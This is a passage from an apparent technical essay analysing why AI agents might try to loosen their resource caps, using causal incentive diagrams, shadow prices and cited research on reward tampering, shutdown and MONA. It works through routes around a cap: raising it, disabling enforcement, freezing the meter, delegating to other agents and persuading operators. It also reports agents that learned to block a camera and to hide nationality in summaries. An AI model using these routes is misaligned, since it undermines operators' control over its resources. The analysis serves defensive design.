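The last column differs from the actual score in every row. An agent that picks randomly between *raise* and *disable* when the cap is eight also scores below 10 once both variables are replaced, so the pair satisfies the definition under every optimal policy. The joint test also has the same result before and after the operator protects enforcement, while the results of the separate tests swap.

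Joint testing can also matter when there are no ties. Suppose the agent's only alternative to working is a one-hour *reset* that sets the cap level to 20 and switches enforcement off. With a starting cap of six, *reset* is the only optimal plan and scores 10. If only the level returned to six, the agent would still score 10, because enforcement is off. If only enforcement came back on, the agent would still score 10, because a cap of 20 is more than it needs. Separate tests therefore show no incentive for either variable, but a joint test does show one, because the agent would score 5 if both returned to their old values.

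*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) addresses the same difficulty with human intentions. In its example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are going to have lunch, and he gains 50 units of utility from each death. He would still plant it if it would kill only one of them, whichever one that was, so a test that considers the deaths one at a time would conclude that he intended neither. The paper's definition therefore looks for a set of outcomes that together account for the action, and requires that no smaller subset accounts for it.

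The requirement about smaller parts also matters for caps, because a joint test is easy to pass. Without that requirement, enforcement and the unread activity log would together satisfy the definition at a cap of six, although the log contributes nothing. An analyst can avoid this by testing the pair first and then each member. At a cap of six, enforcement alone accounts for the result. If the agent cannot affect enforcement, the cap's level alone accounts for it. At a cap of eight, the result requires both the level and enforcement.

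Adding the meter to the pair would make the test show an incentive even in an agent that has no way to loosen its cap. An agent that can change neither the level nor enforcement does best by working, but it would score 5 instead of 6 if the meter reading were what it is under *raise*. If the agent can falsify the meter, the diagram should have a separate node for the falsification, which the analyst can add to the pair.

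An operator may also want to know which method a particular agent was using at a cap of eight. The agent's intention can show this, since it concerns the policy the agent actually followed. The test compares the agent's plan with *work*. If the agent chose *disable*, then *work* with enforcement guaranteed to be off would be just as good, so it intended to affect enforcement. If it chose *raise*, then by the same reasoning it intended to affect the level. But the result depends on the comparison. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner compare an action with a reference set of alternatives, and if that set includes the tied plan, the agent intended nothing under their definition, because it could have switched plans at no loss. They suggest that a natural default, such as doing nothing or doing what everyone expects, is often the right comparison. For a capped agent, that default would be *work*.

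### What the agent would change if it could

A variable has *value of control* if the agent could do better by setting it, even if none of its actions can affect it. Everitt and colleagues compare the best expected utility the agent can get by choosing only its policy with the best it could get by choosing both its policy and the rule that determines the variable. The value of control is positive if the second is higher.

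With a cap of six, the agent that can change neither the cap level nor enforcement can score at most 6. If it could choose the enforcement state, it would switch enforcement off, work for ten hours and score 10. If it could choose a level of nine, it would score 9. Both variables have positive value of control, but the agent has no instrumental control incentive over either.

Carey and colleagues point out that value of control overstates what shapes an agent's behaviour. By that standard, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately, even if it has no means of doing so. The overstatement can be useful to the operator of a capped agent, because the agent would have a reason to influence any variable with value of control if the diagram turned out to be missing an arrow. Everitt and colleagues give this reason in their 2019 paper for taking such variables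 seriously even when the agent can't influence them in the model. Their example is the game *Super Mario*, in which the right sequence of ordinary moves can make the game run arbitrary code. A designer drawing a diagram of the game would probably have left out an arrow from the player's moves to the program.

An analyst can also test for value of control using only the diagram's arrows. The diagram admits positive value of control for a variable if a directed path leads from that variable to a utility node after the analyst has removed every information link that can't help the agent. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends how much a person should eat, based on the step count from a fitness tracker. The system also receives an estimate of walking distance, calculated from the step count alone. The estimate adds no information, so the link from it is *nonrequisite*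 and improving the estimate would be worthless. A more accurate step count would be valuable because it would lead to better recommendations. Similarly, an agent that learns its cap from an unreliable dashboard could gain from a better dashboard even if the cap stayed the same.

Every variable that passes the path test for an instrumental control incentive also passes the one for value of control, because the path from the decision through the variable to the utility includes a path from the variable to the utility. Everitt and colleagues therefore call the incentive a refinement of value of control. This relation holds for diagrams, but it can fail for a specific set of numbers. In the running example with a cap of six and everything within reach, the agent already scores 10, the maximum for the task. Setting enforcement directly would save it two hours but earn it no more points, so enforcement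 has no value of control, even though the agent has an instrumental control incentive over it.

An operator who used value of control to decide what to protect could therefore miss the variable the agent is already exploiting. It is safer to calculate value of control after removing the agent's own means of loosening the cap, as in the case where the best score was 6. The calculation then identifies both the cap's level and its enforcement as variables to protect.

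### Planning within the cap

An agent under a cap should take the cap into account, for example by choosing a method that takes six hours or less if it has six hours. *Agent Incentives* formalizes this as a *response incentive*. A policy responds to a variable if changing that variable from outside would, in some circumstances, change the decision. The agent has a response incentive if every optimal policy responds to the variable. The policy stays fixed when the variable changes, so the change can affect the decision only through something the agent observes.

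Everitt and colleagues note that a response incentive on a shutdown button may be desirable, since the operator wants the system to react when someone presses it. But a response incentive on race is undesirable in their other main example, a university's system for predicting students' grades, because it means that every optimal policy treats some applicants unfairly.

The running example has no response incentives, because the agent observes nothing that varies. Suppose instead that the operator sets the starting cap at either six or twelve hours, and the agent sees which before it plans. The agent can choose between a thorough method and a quick one. The thorough method takes ten hours and scores 10 if finished and 0 otherwise. The quick method takes five hours and scores 5. If the agent can't change the cap or its enforcement, every optimal policy uses the quick method under a six-hour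 cap and the thorough one under a twelve-hour cap, so the agent has a response incentive on the starting cap.

The graphical criterion is a directed path from the variable to the decision, again after removing nonrequisite links. Here the path is the information link from the starting cap to D. This link is requisite because the starting cap determines whether the thorough method scores 10 or 0, so the agent does better by knowing it. An email repeating the cap would be a nonrequisite observation, like the estimate of walking distance, because the agent would already know it.

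Now suppose the agent can disable enforcement, which takes two hours, as before. Under either starting cap, it can do so, use the thorough method and score 10. Always doing this is therefore optimal, so the agent no longer needs to know its starting cap and the response incentive disappears. The path from the starting cap to the decision remains, however, and the diagram still admits the incentive.

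A response incentive doesn't prove good behaviour either. Suppose that disabling enforcement also lowers the agent's score by half a point. Under a cap of twelve, the agent scores highest by using the thorough method and leaving enforcement alone, which earns 10 rather than 9.5. Under a cap of six, it scores highest by disabling enforcement and then using the thorough method, which earns 9.5 rather than the 5 from the quick method. Every optimal policy therefore responds to the starting cap, but does so by disabling enforcement whenever the cap is tight. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the graph can show whether an agent has an incentive to respond, but not whether it will respond appropriately.

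The instrumental control incentive distinguishes these cases because its definition depends on what the agent has observed. After seeing a cap of six, the agent with the half-point penalty has an incentive over enforcement, because if enforcement were back on, it would have four hours left, fail to finish and score −0.5. After seeing a cap of twelve, it has no such incentive, since the thorough method fits within the cap. The agent that can't change the cap or its enforcement has no such incentive after seeing either number, though it still plans around the cap it sees.

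## Measuring how much the agent gains from a looser cap

The tests for an incentive over a cap show only whether the incentive exists. An operator also needs to know how much the agent would gain from a looser cap, because a large gain can make loosening it worthwhile for the agent even when that is slow or risky.

Let V(c) be the highest score the agent can reach under a cap of c hours if it leaves the cap and its enforcement alone. In the running example, V(c) is the smaller of c and 10. The *shadow price* of the cap is the slope of V, which is the gain from one more hour. In the example, it is one point per hour when the cap is below 10 hours and zero when the cap is above 10.

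At a cap of 10, *work*, *raise* and *disable* all score 10. Raising the cap or disabling enforcement would not increase the score from *work*, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive over the cap or its enforcement. The diagram still admits both incentives, because its arrows are the same at every cap. The agent loses nothing by loosening the cap, so if it chose among the tied plans at random, it would loosen the cap two times in three. Any small penalty on *raise* and *disable* would break the tie.

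### Prices and unused budget

Two standard results from constrained optimisation connect the slope of V to the agent's use of its budget. Both start by replacing the cap with a penalty of λ points per hour. *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) treats λ as a penalty per unit of compute. When λ is zero, its allocation rule gives every problem the maximum budget. As λ rises, the rule reduces budgets, starting with the easiest problems.

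According to the *envelope result*, the slope of V at c equals the price per hour at which the agent would choose to use exactly c hours. Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2025) state this result in *CLAUSE* for three cooperating agents that answer questions from a database of linked facts. The agents have separate budgets for edits, steps and tokens, and the price of each budget equals the accuracy they would gain from one more unit of it. In the running example, each hour up to the tenth earns one point, so if the agent is charged one point per hour, it does equally well with any number of hours up to ten. That includes the cap of six, so the price there is 1.

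The other result, *complementary slackness*, is that if an optimal agent leaves hours unused, the shadow price is zero, meaning that one more hour would be worth nothing to it. The reverse doesn't hold, because at a cap of 10 the agent uses all ten hours but would gain nothing from an eleventh.

These results require V to have a single slope at c. At a cap of 10, V has a corner instead, and any price between 0 and 1 would fit. The problem also has to be convex, which roughly means that a mixture of two options is itself an option. Zhao and colleagues meet this condition by limiting average use over many episodes, but a hard cap limits use in every run.

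In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a quick method that earns 5 points in five hours and a thorough one that earns 10 points in ten hours, or nothing if unfinished. Under a hard cap of six hours, the agent does best with the quick method. One more hour would add no points, but four more would add five, so the cap binds even though its shadow price is zero. If the six-hour cap applied only to the average across runs, the agent could use the thorough method in a fifth of its runs and the quick one in the rest, averaging 6 points. Raising that cap to seven hours would raise the average to 7 points, so the shadow price is 1 point per hour.

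Reasoning tasks can show a similar pattern. Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, varied the token limit of a mathematics model and found that success followed an S-shaped curve, staying close to zero up to a threshold, rising quickly after it and then levelling off. On a hard problem, a large increase in the limit may therefore help a lot even when a small one does nothing. An operator who estimated the shadow price by adding a few tokens would miss the gain from a larger increase.

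### The break-even cost of loosening a cap

For larger changes, it is safer to compare values of V than to rely on its slope. Suppose an agent can raise its cap by r hours, and doing so takes k hours that count against the cap. The agent ends up with c + r − k hours for the task, so the raise pays if

V(c + r − k) > V(c)

In the running example, this holds when c is below 10 and k is below r. Raising the cap by three hours therefore helps the agent only if the cap binds and making the change takes less than three hours. The agent must also be able to finish the change before the cap stops it.

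The agent breaks even when the raise procedure takes three hours, whether the cap is 6 or 9.5, because the raise replaces the hours the procedure uses. The gain from a one-hour procedure does depend on the cap: it is two points at 6 and half a point at 9.5. The break-even level of a penalty in points shrinks with the gain, so a one-point penalty would deter the agent at 9.5 but not at 6 if *raise* were its only way around the cap.

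Detection is one way to impose a cost in points. Suppose the operator sometimes discovers that the agent has loosened the cap and then sets its score to zero. The last column gives the chance of discovery at which the agent does equally well by leaving the cap alone:

| Cap in hours | Score from *work* | Score from *raise* | Score from *disable* | Break-even chance of discovery |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
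| 4 | 4 | 6 | 10 | 60% |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 40% |
| 8 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 20% |
| 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An operator who can discover only one in four changes to the cap can deter this agent when the cap is eight hours of compute, but not when it is six. The extra two hours may cost less than better monitoring.

### Open-ended tasks

That remedy works only if the task has an end. Suppose instead that the agent is improving a piece of software and V(c) = 10 ln(1 + c). Each hour adds less than the one before, but always adds something. The slope is 10/(1 + c), which is 2 points per hour at a cap of 4 and 0.5 at a cap of 19. Because the slope is positive at every finite cap, no finite cap removes the incentive.

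A generous cap still weakens the incentive to loosen it. Raising the cap by three hours, which takes the agent one hour, adds about 3.4 points to its score at a cap of 4 hours and slightly less than 1 point at a cap of 19 hours, so a one-point penalty would deter the agent only in the second case. The same penalty wouldn't deter the agent from disabling enforcement, because its score could grow without limit if there were no cap.

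A resource penalty can give an open-ended task a stopping point. With a penalty of 0.5 points per hour, the agent does best by stopping at 19 hours, when the gain from more time equals the penalty. Any cap above 19 hours then has no effect on when the agent stops.

It is hard to tell from data whether a real task is open-ended. *AIRA_2* (2026) fitted a curve to the results of AI research agents over 72 hours, with one to eight agents working on each task. The fitted score approaches its maximum without ever reaching it, so the shadow price falls but never becomes zero. The fit supports diminishing returns, but it can't settle whether the gains eventually stop, because the paper had already chosen a formula in which they never do.

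### Tasks of unknown length

An agent may not know how much time it needs. Suppose a task takes either 5 or 15 hours with equal probability, and each hour of work earns a point until the task is complete. The average requirement is 10 hours, but a cap of 10 still binds:

| Cap | Score if the task needs 5 hours | Score if it needs 15 hours | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
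| 15 | 5 | 15 | 10 |

Raising the cap from 10 to 15 hours gains the agent 2.5 points in expectation. The shadow price between those caps is 0.5 points per hour, because an extra hour helps only if the task is long.

How many points the agent would give up to raise its cap depends on what it knows when it decides. If it has to decide before starting, it gains from the higher cap only if it loses less than 2.5 points by making the change. If it can first work for five hours and see whether the task is complete, it can leave the cap alone on short tasks and give up as many as 5 points to raise it on long ones. An operator who tested this agent only on short tasks would see no reason for it to raise the cap.

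### What agents do with larger budgets

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave web-search agents different limits on tool calls. On average, an agent built on the model Gemini 2.5 Pro made 13.77 searches per question with a budget of 30 and 14.24 with a budget of 100. These averages suggest that the cap of 30 was slack, but the share of questions on which the agent reached its cap gives a fuller picture:

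| Model | Search budget | Average searches | Questions that reached the cap | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 13.77 | 9.24% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 13.95 | 0.79% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 14.24 | 0% | 12.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 22.77 | 42.81% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 28.88 | 14.22% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 29.93 | 2.60% | 10.0% |

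The cap of 30 could have affected the Pro agent on only about one question in eleven. Its accuracy was 2.1 points higher with a cap of 100, a small difference given that accuracy at 100 varied by about 1.2 points across repeated runs. The Flash agent reached the cap of 30 on 43 per cent of questions, but gained only one point from the higher cap. Frequently reaching a cap is therefore weak evidence of a high shadow price.

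The results also measure the agents Liu and colleagues built, whereas V(c) is the best score attainable. Complementary slackness applies only to an agent that uses its budget optimally, and the Pro agent didn't. It often stopped because it judged its answer sufficient or was stuck, without knowing how many calls remained. When Liu and colleagues showed it the remaining budget after every tool call, its accuracy at a budget of 100 rose from 12.6 to 14.6 per cent. A system that also planned its searches and checked its answers reached 24.6 per cent. On a set of Chinese-language questions, the standard agent scored no higher than 30.7 per cent at any budget of 30 or more, while the accuracy of the fuller system's first answers rose from 29.8 per cent at a budget of 3 to 37.4 per cent at 200. A cap that is slack for the current agent could therefore bind after an upgrade.

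Better budgeting can also lower the gain from a looser cap. Liu and colleagues ran a coding agent on 500 software tasks, where the cap was clearly binding. The agent solved 36.8 per cent of them with 50 tool calls, 53.2 per cent with 60 and 63.0 per cent with 70. When it could see its remaining budget, it solved 55.4 per cent with 50 calls and 70.0 per cent with 70. Raising the cap from 50 to 70 calls therefore added 26.2 percentage points when the agent couldn't see its budget and 14.6 when it could. A measured curve is thus a lower bound on V(c), but its slope may be higher or lower than the true shadow price.

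Budget also goes unused on longer tasks. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied 665 runs on AutoLab, a set of research-engineering tasks with limits of 2 to 12 hours, and 1,517 runs on FrontierSWE, a software benchmark with a 20-hour limit. The agent itself ended 66 per cent of the AutoLab runs, and 77 per cent of the FrontierSWE runs ended before the deadline.

To estimate how much the agents lost by stopping early, Zheng and colleagues found other runs of the same model on the same task that had similar scores at the stopping point but kept going. By the deadline, those runs had gained a further 4.8 points on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE. The comparison is indirect because nobody made the stopped agents continue, but it is still a good reason not to conclude from unused hours that the shadow price is zero. The agents also weren't responding to the clock, since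 they checked it in only about a tenth of AutoLab runs.

Zheng and colleagues also found that when a run was 10 points behind other runs by the same model, it gained 2.4 points more than those runs over the next tenth of the budget on AutoLab, and 3.0 points more on FrontierSWE. The time since a run's last improvement did not predict the size of its next one. An operator can therefore look for runs with a high shadow price among those that score low relative to comparable runs, not only among those that are still improving.

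Several measurements show that the gain per unit of budget usually falls as the agent uses more of its budget. On AutoLab, average progress slowed from a rate of 79.7 points per full budget early on to 9.1 in the last two fifths. Agents that had stopped working accounted for 28 per cent of the slowdown. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) tracked an agent that trains other models. On school mathematics problems, about 90 per cent of its improvement came in the first half of its token budget, and the last 11 million tokens or so added 2.1 points.

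It also matters whether a cap applies to each run or to all runs together. *Infrathon* (2026), a benchmark on speeding up AI infrastructure, compared one long run with the best of several short runs with the same total computing time. The long run won nine of twelve comparisons. On one group of tasks, however, the best of four short runs averaged 102.6 per cent of the long run's score. For tasks like these, a cap on each run would do little to lower an agent's score if the agent could start more runs, so the operator would need to cap the total across runs.

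An agent can also estimate a shadow price as it works. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) describes a scheduler for an agent that can use some of its actions to recheck stored facts that go out of date. The scheduler raises its shadow price for an action while the cap binds and lowers it while the cap is slack, and it rechecks a fact only if the expected benefit exceeds that price. With no cap, it used 11.0 per cent of steps for rechecks. A policy that rechecked eagerly used 70.7 per cent, so a cap of 20 per cent would restrict only the eager policy.

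### Cutting runs off or pricing overspending

Besides the cut-off and the fixed penalties described earlier, Lamb and colleagues tested two schemes whose penalties adjust during training. *Rate* applies a flat penalty when the agent exceeds its budget, and raises the penalty for a given budget if the agent exceeds that budget too often. *Dual* adds a penalty that grows with the size of the excess.

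The middle column below is for the earlier example of an agent that has a budget of 10 steps and needs 12, but now with nothing to stop it. The last column gives the average gap, in percentage points, between each scheme's success rate within budget and the best scheme's at the same budget.

| Scheme | Score for solving the task at step 12 | Average gap to the best scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trunc (cut-off) | 1 | 7.56 |
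| Rate | 0 to 1, depending on the price | 7.46 |
| Gate-Neg | −1 | 6.00 |
| Gate | 0 | 3.33 |
| Dual | 0.4 to 0.9, depending on the price | 2.92 |

Pricing did not always beat the cut-off by much, since Rate was almost as far behind as Trunc. Lamb and colleagues attribute Trunc's weakness to the loss of steps past the budget, which the agent could learn from even if the run earned nothing. Under Rate, if every attempt at a task exceeds the budget, all of them receive the same charge, so training cannot favour the attempts that used less. Dual's second charge can separate them. Gate-Neg generally produced the best compliance but solved fewer tasks within budget than Gate, perhaps because the agent became too cautious near the limit. Most of the comparisons used one training run per scheme, so the small difference between Dual and Gate may not replicate.

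Because compliance was imperfect, Lamb and colleagues conclude that a strict budget still requires a cut-off in deployment. For an agent that maximises its training score, the middle column shows the gain from getting past that cut-off. An unfinished task scores 0 under Dual if the agent stays within budget, while finishing at step 12 scores at least 0.4. Dual had the smallest average gap, but the agent has more to gain from a broken cap under Dual than under Gate, provided the score still uses the original budget.

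## Cutting the agent's influence over the cap

An operator can remove an agent's incentive to loosen its cap by removing its ability to do so. In the diagram, this requires removing every directed path from the decision D to either the cap level B or the enforcement state M. The path criterion then rules out an instrumental control incentive over either variable, however much the agent would gain from a looser cap.

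In the running example, the operator has two arrows to remove. The table gives the score of each plan when the operator has removed neither, one or both:

| Arrows that remain | *Work* | *Raise* | *Disable* | Best plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D to B and D to M | 6 | 8 | 10 | *disable* |
| D to B only | 6 | 8 | 4 | *raise* |
| D to M only | 6 | 5 | 10 | *disable* |
| Neither | 6 | 5 | 4 | *work* |

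With both arrows gone, an attempt to loosen the cap takes an hour or two and achieves nothing, so the agent does best by working. Protecting only the cap level would not have helped, because the agent was going to disable enforcement anyway.

The cap still binds, however, and a cap of 10 would raise the agent's score to 10, so both variables keep their value of control. The incentive returns if the operator has overlooked a route or if one opens during the run. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt et al.) notes that designers often know which arrows exist because the arrows follow from their own design choices. It also acknowledges that relationships that change over time are hard to represent in causal diagrams. A permission that the agent gains halfway through a run, perhaps by finding a password in a shared folder, is harder to draw than one the operator grants.

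### Settings, processes, meters and other agents

Removing the agent's permission to edit the settings blocks the most direct way to change the cap, but indirect ways can remain. In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer. The agent works out how to write its own update, which replaces its reward function with one that always gives the maximum reward. A cap that arrives over a network has the same weakness if the enforcement program accepts new values without checking who sent them. The operator therefore has to protect every file and channel from which that program reads the cap.

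Protecting the process that stops the run also takes more than permissions. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) represent an agent's decision to obey a shutdown request separately from the shutdown itself. The agent's decision determines whether the run ends if the environment only sends a message at six hours asking it to stop, but not if the environment kills the process. Carey and Everitt also count a system as shut down only when any agents it has created have shut down too, so a cap that kills the main program but leaves its background jobs running fails this condition.

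The meter needs different treatment. The operator can't remove the arrow from D to Q, because the meter has to record the hours the agent uses, but can prevent the agent from falsifying the reading. Suppose the agent can spend an hour freezing the meter. The reading then stays at one, below the cap of six, so the agent works for ten hours and scores 10. The cap level stays at six and enforcement stays on throughout the run, so testing only those two variables wouldn't reveal the tampering. The operator therefore has to remove the arrow from D to the separate node for falsification, which can be done by putting the meter on a machine the agent can't reach.

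An agent can also get around its cap without changing it. Suppose the capped agent spends one of its six hours writing instructions for another agent, which has four spare hours. The capped agent then works for five hours and the other for four, so together they earn 9 points. Carey and Everitt mention outsourcing as a reason why switching a system off may have no effect. In the diagram, the other agent's hours need their own node, with an arrow from D and another to the task result. The operator can remove the incentive to delegate by counting delegated hours toward the same cap. Delegating then scores 5, because one of the six hours goes on instructions, while working alone scores 6.

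### The person who sets the limit

The agent's path to the cap through the operator is similar to one that Carey and Everitt study for shutdown. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. It can steer the conversation so that the person doesn't want to stop, and it can open a new chat window after the person has asked it to stop. A directed path runs from the chatbot's first decision, through the person's request and the chatbot's response, to whether it shuts down.

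Carey and Everitt define three conditions for keeping a person in control of shutdown:

- *Obedience*: the agent shuts down whenever the person requests it.
- *Vigilance*: the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, they would expect to be worse off letting the agent continue.
- *Caution*: shutting the agent down would leave the person, on average, no worse off than a neutral baseline.

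They prove that if an agent's policy ensures all three, the person's expected utility is at least as high as that baseline.

A vigilant operator can end up refusing useful requests when the agent controls the information. Suppose three more hours always raise the agent's score, so it always asks for them. Granting them takes 2 points from the operator. On half of all tasks, the extra hours produce work worth 3 points to the operator, and on the rest they produce nothing of value. If every request looks the same, a vigilant operator refuses them all, including the half worth granting, because the hours are worth only 1.5 points on average. Independent information about the task would let the operator grant only the useful requests.

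Caution matters because an agent can make it harmful to refuse an extension. For example, an agent with a six-hour cap might start moving a company's records to a new database in its fifth hour, so that stopping it at six hours would leave the records unusable. The operator would then have a good reason to extend the cap, even if the agent never asked.

An agent that meets all three conditions can still manipulate people about its budget. Carey and Everitt give the example of an agent that cures cancer and also manipulates a person into giving it more compute. The person is better off letting the agent continue, so even a vigilant person might not request shutdown. The conditions protect the person's ability to stop the agent, but not every other decision about it, including how large its budget should be.

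To remove the path from the agent's requests to the cap, the operator has to set the cap before the run and keep it unchanged, whatever the agent produces. Asking for more hours then only wastes an hour. The drawback is that the operator can't grant even justified requests.

### Separating one run from the next

Even if the operator fixes the cap before each run, the agent may be able to influence the cap for the next one. Suppose it can spend the last hour of a run on a report that persuades the operator to allow nine hours next time:

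| Last hour of the first run | First run | Second run | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works on the task | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Writes the report | 5 | 9 | 14 |

An agent that maximises the total score writes the report, while an agent that maximises only its score in the current run keeps working. In the second case, a path still leads from the first run's decision to the second run's cap, but it doesn't continue to anything the agent maximises. By the path criterion, the agent therefore has no incentive to influence the later cap.

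*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes a theoretical agent designed around this kind of separation. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its text output and types in replies and rewards. Each run, or *episode*, has a time limit. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any remaining steps earn zero reward. The agent maximises only the current episode's reward, and it can't affect the outside world until that reward is final. Suppose only someone outside the room could change the time limit. By the time the agent could influence that person, a longer limit couldn't increase its reward.

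However, the agent plans with a model it has learned, so the true causal structure doesn't determine how it behaves. Cohen and colleagues describe two models that could fit its experience equally well. In one, the reward is what the operator types, and in the other, it is the number stored in the computer's memory. An agent using the second model might trick the operator into starting something outside the room that would later change the stored number. If nobody has tampered with the memory, the agent can't tell from past data which model is right.

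Their solution is to penalise models according to how much memory they need to predict events during an episode. A model that tracks only the room should need less memory than one that also tracks the outside world. The results depend on two assumptions:

- The agent initially gives some probability to the true model of its environment and to the true policy of a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some episodes.
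- Any sufficiently accurate model in which the agent's actions affect its current reward through the outside world needs more memory than the true model.

Under the first assumption, the agent consults its mentor less and less, and eventually earns at least about as much reward as the mentor would. Cohen and colleagues prove that if the second assumption also holds, the agent probably reaches a point after which it never plans with a model that includes a route through the outside world to its current reward. This probability approaches 1 as the memory penalty becomes more severe.

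The result depends mostly on the second assumption, which has little evidence behind it. Cohen and colleagues found that among agents scoring above the median on a public leaderboard, memory use increased with the size of the environment. That fits the assumption, but it doesn't show that every accurate model with an outside route must be larger. The proof also covers only the long run, earlier episodes get only an informal argument, and the algorithm needs far too much computation to run.

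The agent can still influence the operator inside the room. It could deceive the operator into giving high rewards, or threaten to cause damage outside. Cohen and colleagues doubt that such a threat would be credible, because the agent can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could leave the room and do nothing. But if the operator could extend the time limit from inside, the agent would again have a path to the cap within the episode.

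Training can also favor agents that raise their own future caps, even when each agent's reward covers only a single run. Suppose an agent writes the persuasive report in every run. It scores 5 in its first run. In each later run it has nine hours, spends one on the report and scores 8. An agent that never writes the report always scores 6. If developers train many agents and keep those with the highest average score over many runs, they will select the one that writes the report.

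*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied this problem in systems that can change their own future inputs. Adding meta-learning, in which an outer process adjusts how a system learns, can reveal hidden incentives. In a simulated recommender, strong meta-learners improved their performance by changing the inputs they would later receive. Both meta-learning and Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, sometimes failed simple tests for this behaviour, but passed when Krueger and colleagues applied a countermeasure. An operator who relies on separate runs therefore has to check the whole training process as well as the reward within each run.

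### Shorter horizons within a run

Separating runs doesn't help if the agent can change the cap during a run. The training method in *MONA* goes further by optimising one action at a time. It adds an overseer's approval to each action's immediate reward.

Suppose each step in the running example lasts one hour. An agent trained in the ordinary way would give up a point in the first hour to raise the cap, because that increases its total from 6 to 8. Under MONA, the later points don't count towards the first action. Working earns 1 point immediately and raising the cap earns 0, so the agent raises the cap only if the overseer's approval for raising it exceeds the approval for working by more than 1 point.

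MONA works only if the steps are small. If the agent chooses a whole plan in one step, as in the original version of the example, MONA is no different from ordinary training. It also can't prevent an agent from loosening the cap if a single command both switches off enforcement and finishes the task.

The closest published experiment to a cap is *Camera Dropbox*, one of three in *MONA*. On a small grid, an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera ends the run when it detects a box going in. If the agent first blocks the camera with one box, the run continues and it can score with both boxes. Agents that planned only one step ahead pushed a single box into the hole, as intended, while those that planned further ahead learned to block the camera. The camera limits successes rather than resources, but blocking it resembles *disable* because both prevent a mechanism from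 ending the run.

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took final figures from the original project's released data for agents that use neural networks:

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Behaved as intended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |

The approval in this experiment was calculated from the intended behaviour, which an operator rarely has. Heath replaced it with approval from models trained to predict whether an action would lead to intended behaviour or to hacking. The best agent trained this way never hacked, but behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The lack of hacking is therefore weak evidence that learned approval prevents it, since an agent that has barely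 learned to push a box into a hole has had little chance to learn to block a camera.

How the overseer decides what to approve matters more than the short horizon. In another experiment in *MONA*, a language model rewrites a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality and then decides whether to accept it. The data reward decisions based on nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality in its summary, but under MONA it did not. When the researchers instead based approval on a frozen second model's decisions from the summary, the model trained with MONA also learned to convey nationality, using the summary's tone to influence the frozen model.

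Approval based on results would have the same effect on a capped agent. Suppose the overseer approves each action according to how many points the agent can earn afterward. After an hour of work, the agent can earn five more points under the original cap, for a total of six. After an hour spent raising the cap, it can earn eight more, so it raises the cap. *MONA* includes a proof that if approval equals the future reward of an optimal policy, the agent learns a policy that is optimal for the original reward. That policy loosens a binding cap if doing so takes little enough time or effort.

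Approval based on the overseer's own judgement avoids this, but gives the agent an incentive to convince the overseer that a higher cap is a good idea. The agent may also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. *MONA* does not guarantee that an agent won't find a way around the cap by accident, through actions that looked worthwhile for other reasons. In January 2025, its developers thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

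### Isolation against more capable agents

In the reward tampering paper, Everitt and colleagues consider isolating or encrypting the process that produces the reward, but they do not expect this to work indefinitely, because "a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defenses". The same argument applies to a cap. A diagram with no path to the enforcement state describes what the operator intended, but a more capable agent may find a path the operator didn't know about.

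The running example shows how this could change the agent's best plan. Suppose the agent spends s hours looking for a way to switch off enforcement and succeeds with probability p. If it succeeds, it scores 10. If it fails, it has 6 − s hours left for the task. Searching beats working when

10p + (6 − s)(1 − p) > 6, or p > s / (4 + s)

A one-hour search is worth the agent's time only if its chance of success is above 20 per cent. If the agent can search in six minutes, a 2.4 per cent chance is enough. A more capable agent will probably search faster and succeed more often, so defences that make searching a waste of time for one agent may not deter its successor.

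The operator can also reduce the agent's gain from a successful search, which is the 4 in the formula. A cap of nine hours lowers the gain to 1 point and raises the break-even chance for a one-hour search to 50 per cent. Everitt and colleagues prefer to change the agent's objective so that tampering doesn't help it, and they note that many of their proposed changes can work together. The operator can add isolation to these changes too. If a change to the scoring rule reduced the gain to zero, the agent would never gain by searching, even if success were certain. If a flaw in the new rule left a gain of half a point, a one-hour search would still need a 67 per cent chance of success to break even, and isolation could keep the actual chance below that.

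## Scoring the agent against a reference cap

An operator who can't fully isolate a cap can still change what the agent gains by loosening it. Everitt and colleagues, in their work on reward tampering, propose several objectives that give an agent no reason to tamper, even if it has the means. Applied directly to a cap, these objectives don't remove the incentive, because a cap changes what happens in the world and not just how the agent values it. A scoring rule inspired by them does remove it in the running example, by giving credit only for work the agent does within a fixed number of hours.

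### Remedies for reward tampering

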